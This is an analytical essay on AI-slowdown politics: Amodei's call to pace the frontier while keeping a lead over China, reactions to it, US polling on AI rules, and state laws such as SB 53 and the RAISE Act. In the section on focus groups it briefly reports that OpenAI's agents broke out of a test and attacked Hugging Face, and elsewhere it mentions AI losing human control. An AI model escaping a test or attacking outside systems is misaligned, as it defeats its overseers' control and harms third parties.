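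Amodei wanted tighter chip controls and better protection against theft of AI models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thought such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds a tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two requests are compatible, because holding China back would give American companies more room to be careful. The timing is a bigger problem, because the measures would widen the lead over several years and Amodei feared a disaster within a year.

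How much delay his condition allows also depends on whether China slows down when America does. Suppose America's lead is L months and American companies delay their progress by d months. If a fraction k of that delay carries over to China, the lead shrinks by d(1 − k), so it runs out when

d = L/(1 − k).

Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. With an eight-month lead over China, America could delay by only eight months before losing that lead, if its delay didn't also slow China. To delay for a year without falling behind, America would need China to slow by four months, a third of the delay. For a two-year delay, China would have to slow by 16 months, or two thirds.

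There is some reason to expect a carry-over. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 fits this argument. Nobody has measured k, but an advocate who accepts Amodei's condition could cite the carry-over to ask for a longer slowdown than the lead alone would allow.

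Amodei's view of the lead also limits the agreements he can seek with Beijing. He listed possible agreements ranging from bans on particular uses, such as making biological weapons, through shared testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to a broad limit on AI progress. Kumari explains that he wanted any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. The more decisive someone believes a small lead to be, the fewer agreements meet either condition.

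Amodei compared the speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training the next AI model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The newspaper also applies the race model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues to Amodei's essay. In that model, if the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, greater fear of a catastrophe will make the laggard stop, but cutting its chip supply will not. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and only one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

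### Support from rivals and a refusal from Trump

The heads of competing laboratories backed Amodei within two days. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

When reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) also quotes him as conceding that "we could put guardrails", although he thought people were warning of things that wouldn't happen. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that two days after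 the essay appeared, he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

Trump and Amodei agreed that America had to stay ahead. Amodei had tried to preempt objections to a slowdown by promising time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Trump's quoted replies don't mention that promise or the limit it set on a slowdown. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd. The plan was therefore accused of helping China even though it included an explicit condition about China.

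This comes close to entrapment, since opponents rejected Amodei's request using a premise he shared. But Trump had ordered a plan for American AI dominance in his first week back in office, and in the quoted remarks he doesn't use Amodei's earlier warnings against him. Trump would very probably have given the same answer if Amodei had never written about China.

The shared premise may have kept Amodei from giving one possible reply. Alberto argued that a slowdown need not endanger the West's position because China was too far behind. Amodei would find this awkward to say because he campaigns for chip controls, and that campaign depends on the fear that China could catch up. By Alberto's account, Altman responded indirectly, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, an appeal that doesn't depend on any country being ahead.

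The essay was also unwelcome in Beijing. KPBS reports that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering when asked about it, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it a "grave danger". He thought the label could also influence Western voters, citing a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. He accepted that Amodei's case for chip controls might be sound, but wanted advocates to put more emphasis on what both countries stood to lose.

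The two governments still agreed to regular talks on AI later that month. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in early October Scott Bessent attacked AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable. Amodei had endorsed Bessent's view of a Chinese lead, but nothing in the report suggests that Amodei had persuaded him.

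### Would a Chinese lead be so dangerous?

If Amodei is right about China, any sensible slowdown should respect his condition. Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough military and economic strength to defend themselves. But he finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

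Amodei does not explain what a lead consists of. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories. A country with a slightly better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to build and use drones. A system that could attack American infrastructure in ways America couldn't counter would be a serious threat. But Bauschard would want to know whether it worked outside a test and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

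Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that China's projects may lose control of their AI and that, if they don't, China may use it for conquest. Amodei's comparison with American developers is weaker. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", but elsewhere in the essay he admits that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

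Amodei also has to show that China would use a lead against other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as worrying that China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". That is a good reason to fear what the Chinese government might do to its own citizens with better AI, but it doesn't by itself show that China would use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

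These criticisms make Amodei's condition hard to apply. For democracies to slow down by no more than their lead, someone has to measure that lead, and the result depends on whether they compare models, chips or factories. An opponent of any slowdown can pick the measure on which China is closest. Still, the criticisms don't prove that a Chinese lead would be safe, and a government might reasonably act on a serious danger before anyone had demonstrated it.

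### Conviction, commerce or entrapment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also keep each new model that advanced the frontier out of research on more capable AI for 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

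Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. After reading the sequel to that plan, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. On that assumption, waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks.

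Competition between American companies explains why Anthropic's own delay was so short better than the lead over China does, and it matches the condition in Anthropic's February policy. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is less than a quarter of even a six-month lead, and a delay at Anthropic barely reduces America's lead if OpenAI and Google carry on.

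The lead over China could matter more for the law Amodei wants. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each of Häggström's six generations would total roughly 12 to 18 months, which could exceed the whole American lead. The actual delay would probably be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. Still, an official who took Amodei's condition seriously could use it to argue for a shorter wait than he proposed.

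Amodei's views on China favour a mild slowdown, and his commercial interests give him a separate reason to want one, though this doesn't mean he was insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown would suit a company that is ahead, especially one that wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. The company had gone public by the time of the sequel, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

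Sincere belief explains Amodei's public statements at least as well as the idea that his earlier arguments about China constrained him. He warned senators in July 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and he still held a version of that view in 2026. He also had a separate reason for changing his mind about slowing down. In the September essay, he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 they were capable enough to be worth studying and to be dangerous. He could therefore call for a slowdown without taking back anything he had said about China. There is no public evidence that he privately wanted a longer one.

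His record on China may also have made his call harder to dismiss. Infobae points out that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier with much the same diagnosis of the danger. The heads of rival laboratories endorsed Amodei's proposal, and it would be hard to accuse him of indifference to Chinese power. But Amodei also ran one of the world's leading AI companies and offered rivals a plan they could join without stopping. The published remarks of Altman and Musk don't mention his views on China. His record brought little visible benefit in Washington. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the president and his allies dismissed the industry's concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress remained divided and inactive.

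Amodei's case alone is not enough to separate these explanations, because no one can observe what he would have done if he had kept quiet about China. It also doesn't show how the argument would constrain an advocate at a nonprofit, who has no company to protect but also less influence to lose by changing their mind. But it rules out the strongest version of the critics' claim, that someone who argues for American leadership can never call for a slowdown.

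If Chinese models caught up with American ones, Amodei's condition that democracies stay ahead would rule out slowing down without China's agreement, however dangerous he thought the next model was. Tegmark, who never accepted that America had to win, could still call for the same limits.

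## Whether other arguments win support and laws

An advocate who never argues that America must win stays free to ask for a long slowdown, but defenders of leadership language doubt that anyone in power would listen. Their claim is about officials, so polls of voters can't settle it. But members of Congress have to win elections, so if voters want safety rules for reasons unrelated to China, advocates can give nervous members another reason to support those rules.

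### An experiment from 2018

The closest thing to a direct test of race messages is from 2018, before ChatGPT and before the chip controls. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article with a different message:

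- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

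The nationalist message had no clear effect on support for military investment or for cooperation, and neither did the message with Hawking's words. The article quoting Musk did not clearly change support for cooperation, but it lowered support for military investment. GovAI puts that drop at 27%, though it describes the drop as slight in its *Executive summary*.

This is thin evidence that warnings about a race work better than calls to win it, though critics of dominance language could take it that way. Zhang and Dafoe found one effect in six comparisons, which could be luck, and oddly, a second warning about the same war had no effect. Their comparison group had also just heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment shows only what a nationalist article adds to talk of a race, not what happens when nobody mentions one. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending and cooperation,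 while safety advocates largely disagree about how to win support for rules on American developers.

Respondents didn't see the two policies as opposites. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Among those who had read Musk's warning, the correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. An advocate who wants people to choose cooperation over a build-up has to explain why they can't have both. Of the five problems they considered, respondents thought America and China were most likely to cooperate on keeping AI aligned with human values, though they put the chance at only 48%.

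### Why the polls seem to disagree

Both sides can cite recent polls as evidence of public support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes" on whether Americans think AI is a contest the country must win. RAND funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters would accept losing America's lead in return for stricter rules. He works for Change Research, the polling firm that ran the survey, and names no outside client.

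RAND's survey asked respondents to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. The question didn't mention any trade-offs, so this doesn't show that they think America must win whatever the consequences. Someone could rate both leadership and safety a 10, whereas Change Research's survey made voters choose between the two.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also asked about leadership without a trade-off. It found that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The 43% is much lower than RAND's figure, but many people in the "somewhat important" group might have picked a 6 or a 7 on RAND's scale, so the two results are closer than they look.

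In a seven-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed each participant nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, let either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

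| Survey | Sample | What people judged | Result | Political differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important it is for America to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more, and 37% chose 10 | No party figures |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them American | Pairs of proposals for AI rules | Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points across all countries | Left or right made no clear difference |
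| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether they want stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules | Republicans were less keen, but more of them were for stricter rules than against |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is for America to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% said extremely or very important, and 22% said not too or not at all | 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said extremely or very important |

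Across all seven countries, the preference for safety was about four times as strong as the preferences about who should write the rules or where they should apply. America was among the countries where it was strongest. But the proposals never mentioned China or a race, so the study can't show whether Americans would still choose safety if an opponent told them that a rule would let China win. The Change Research question comes closer to testing this, but it says only that China might take the lead. A voter who doubts that a testing rule would have that effect gives up very little by choosing the rule.

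Many Americans seem to want both American leadership in AI and stricter rules for it. In March 2025 Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters, and a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. Advocates who talk about leadership are therefore repeating what many voters already believe, but they don't need to do so to win majority support for rules.

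A fifth poll found that support for guardrails and copyright protection was more common than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). This compares the popularity of separate ideas and doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose. The sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creative groups whose members fear that AI will take their work, so it has an obvious interest in showing that copyright wins votes.

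### Fear of China and the wish to lead

The Pew figures fit badly with the idea that the more people worry about China's progress, the more they want America to win. More Americans think China is ahead in AI (36%) than think America is (12%), and a third aren't sure. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% to 30%), yet they care much less about American leadership. Women are also more likely than men to think China is ahead, and less likely to call American leadership very important.

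RAND found something similar using a different approach. People who knew more about AI placed more importance on American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND suggests that many Americans value leadership for what the technology offers, and that their worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of competition with China.

Both findings show only which opinions go together, not what effect a speech would have. But they suggest that telling voters China is about to overtake America may help an advocate less than expected, because many voters think China already has.

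This impression is also old. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 52% of respondents asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about America. The researchers warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show how much opinion has changed since.

### Arguments that work without China

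Most people in a 2025 survey favoured a proposed AI rule even after hearing arguments against it. That August, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass tests before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% favoured the tests after hearing both sides, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

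Some arguments in favour were that the government already tests new drugs, that companies cut corners to get ahead of competitors, and that AI had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Others were about bias against some groups and insurers' use of AI to refuse claims. Between 77% and 84% of people found each argument convincing, and Republicans were as receptive as Democrats. One argument included a passing claim that caution would strengthen confidence in American-made AI products, a mild form of leadership language, but people found it no more convincing than the benefit fraud argument.

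Most respondents found the opposing arguments convincing too, though by smaller margins. The most successful, which 69% found convincing, was that federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests. 60% found the warning that caution would hurt innovation convincing. None of the five opposing arguments mentioned China, so the survey left out the objection that matters most here. It also dealt with everyday uses of AI, where a failed test would delay a loan program rather than a company's next frontier model.

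The Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, tested real political language. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, along with a national sample. They showed people quotations from public figures without naming the speakers.

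| Whose words | What they argued | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win by cutting red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

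Only 21% disagreed with Sacks, so his message was not unpopular, and many people seem to have had no strong view. He also combined several claims, so someone who wanted American companies to win but didn't want to cut red tape couldn't say so. The comparison is still useful to advocates because Hawley, a Republican senator who favours guardrails, did better than Sacks by talking about workers and elites.

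### What changed between two rounds of focus groups

Arguments like Hawley's leave safety advocates with a difficulty, because voters may support rules to protect jobs or children and still think that losing control of AI happens only in films. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious looked for a way to lead people from concern about jobs and children to concern about losing control. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about it. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were tested in separate groups.

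Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe an actual case of AI acting against instructions, go on to possible catastrophes, and finish with specific rules. The rules in the winning script included Energy Department tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. The script therefore included some China policy, though well down the list.

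In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable. This worked fairly well with liberals but failed with conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future risks as fearmongering.

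This is limited evidence, partly because the script also changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, the new script replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. A focus group is also a small number of people, chosen for their politics, so it can't show how many voters would react in the same way or how long the effect would last. Engagious didn't test a rival script about beating China, so its results don't show that such a script would have done worse. Its summary names no sponsor, though the firm was plainly looking for messages that would help the case for guardrails.

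In the first round, participants supported the specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps anyone trying to pass a testing law, but it is less helpful to an advocate who will later need voters to accept a long and expensive slowdown, because voters who want tests to protect children haven't agreed to a slowdown.

The starting point may also suit some audiences better than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, half of Democrats but only about a third of Republicans feared losing work or hours to AI.

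### "Nothing will bind China"

China came up in the focus groups anyway. Conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting chips and using them against America. Some conservative men raised the familiar objection that if America regulates itself, nothing will make China do the same, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

The men saw that a rule for one country leaves the other free, so they wanted a rule for both. In Washington, the same objection usually leads to calls for fewer rules. An advocate could answer the men's worry by proposing limits that also apply to China, without promising that America will win.

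In a larger poll with less hopeful results, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether America should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanting to act alone. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in five of the other six countries preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones.

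These results may not contradict the focus groups. "Coordinate with other countries" could mean letting Europeans influence American law rather than signing a treaty that restricts China. The men in the focus groups had also just heard a long argument for guardrails. But on present evidence, it is harder to persuade Republican voters to back an international limit than a test.

Some advocates instead deny that China is a reason to hurry. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, calls the claim that it is one "a self-serving con". He used to run the job site Indeed and now sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI guardrails. He points out that the people who warn about China reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to it. He adds that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and that an American slowdown would probably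 slow them too.

Hyams avoids promising victory, but part of his case still depends on America being well ahead. If Chinese models caught up, he would need another reason for restraint. His point about chip sales would still hold, because it is about whether his opponents are sincere.

### Three state laws

The best evidence on lawmakers comes from California, New York and Illinois, which each have a law on advanced AI (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively). SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies, among other things, and their history shows how a sponsor can get such a law passed without talking about beating China.

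Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. In June, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice recommended making developers more open about their safety practices, and in July Wiener amended the bill to require this. When Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, he spoke of protecting communities while letting the industry thrive, and of building public trust. Wiener spoke of supporting innovation while reducing risk. Both praised California's leadership in AI, but neither presented the law as a way to defeat China.

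The two California bills had the same sponsor and went to the same governor, and Wiener defended both as good for safety and innovation. They differed mainly in what they required. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms and required them to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. SB 53, the weaker bill, became law after SB 1047 failed, and Wiener didn't need a new argument about China to pass it.

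In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. A large part of their case was that leading companies had already promised to have safety plans, and that a law would stop them from dropping those plans when competition made them inconvenient. This argument reverses race talk by making competition a reason for regulation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

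### From state capitals to Congress

All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so their laws are limited evidence of what could pass in Washington. State lawmakers also are not responsible for defense or foreign policy, so they can treat AI as a matter of consumer protection or public safety, whereas a member of Congress may sit on a committee devoted to competition with China. A federal law would usually need votes from both parties in the Senate and the signature of a president who has said he wants nothing to get in the way of America's lead.

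The views of voters in Republican and closely divided places are therefore more informative. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% in each poll preferred guardrails and no more than 8% wanted no regulation. The institute campaigns for oversight, and a choice between guardrails and no regulation makes guardrails look good. But even if the wording inflated support considerably, a majority would still favor guardrails.

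Mark Beall's AI Policy Network, the institute's sister organisation, uses both kinds of argument. The same polls found strong support for keeping AI from America's enemies, and Beall summed them up by saying that AI needs safeguards and "cannot fall into the wrong hands". An earlier poll by the institute, reported by TIME, found that 63% of voters, and 73% of Republicans, thought exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China should be illegal. A candidate in a close race could run on safeguards, on keeping AI from adversaries, or on both.

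Toscano and Stone went further and tested whether a position on AI would lose a candidate votes. They told each person that a Democrat or a Republican in their district held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Republicans nationally were about neutral on candidates who supported federal limits on state AI laws, but this position put off Republican-aligned voters in the six states, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. The researchers advise caution about people's predictions of their own votes.

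Republican members of Congress have some room to support AI rules without losing their voters, and they could justify those rules by talking about children. The Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws and the Humans First letter to Trump both fit this. Neither produced a federal law that requires AI companies to test their models. Majority support in polls does little to help a bill pass if voters care more about other issues and the bill's opponents have a large campaign fund.

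Lawmakers may also differ from the people who elect them. In the seven-country study, people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. That description fits most members of Congress and their staff. If they share the views of their social group, an argument that persuades voters may persuade them less, and defenders of leadership language could be partly right about lawmakers but wrong about the public. However, the study didn't interview any lawmakers.

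### Asking everyone to stop

Campaigns to limit superintelligence have a harder task than campaigns for disclosure, because a limit would require a leading country to give up its chance to win the AI race. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement is a sentence or two long and doesn't mention China or America.

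It attracted people who agree on little else. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Rice and Bannon probably wouldn't have signed a joint statement on how America should deal with China, so leaving the subject out may have made the coalition possible. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. But the institute is a campaigning group that wanted this answer, and the question didn't ask people to weigh a ban against a Chinese lead.

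Signing a statement also takes little effort. The statement left open who would enforce a prohibition and what America should do if China refused, which are the first things an official would ask. In July 2026, another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for international limits, two months before Amodei published his essay with a similar title. America and China held talks later that year but agreed to no limit on what either could build.

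Advocates who use the language of winning have done no better on this point. Beall proposed to Congress that the United States pursue dominance in commercial and military AI, and possibly a treaty on superintelligence. Washington has pursued dominance but has not negotiated a treaty.
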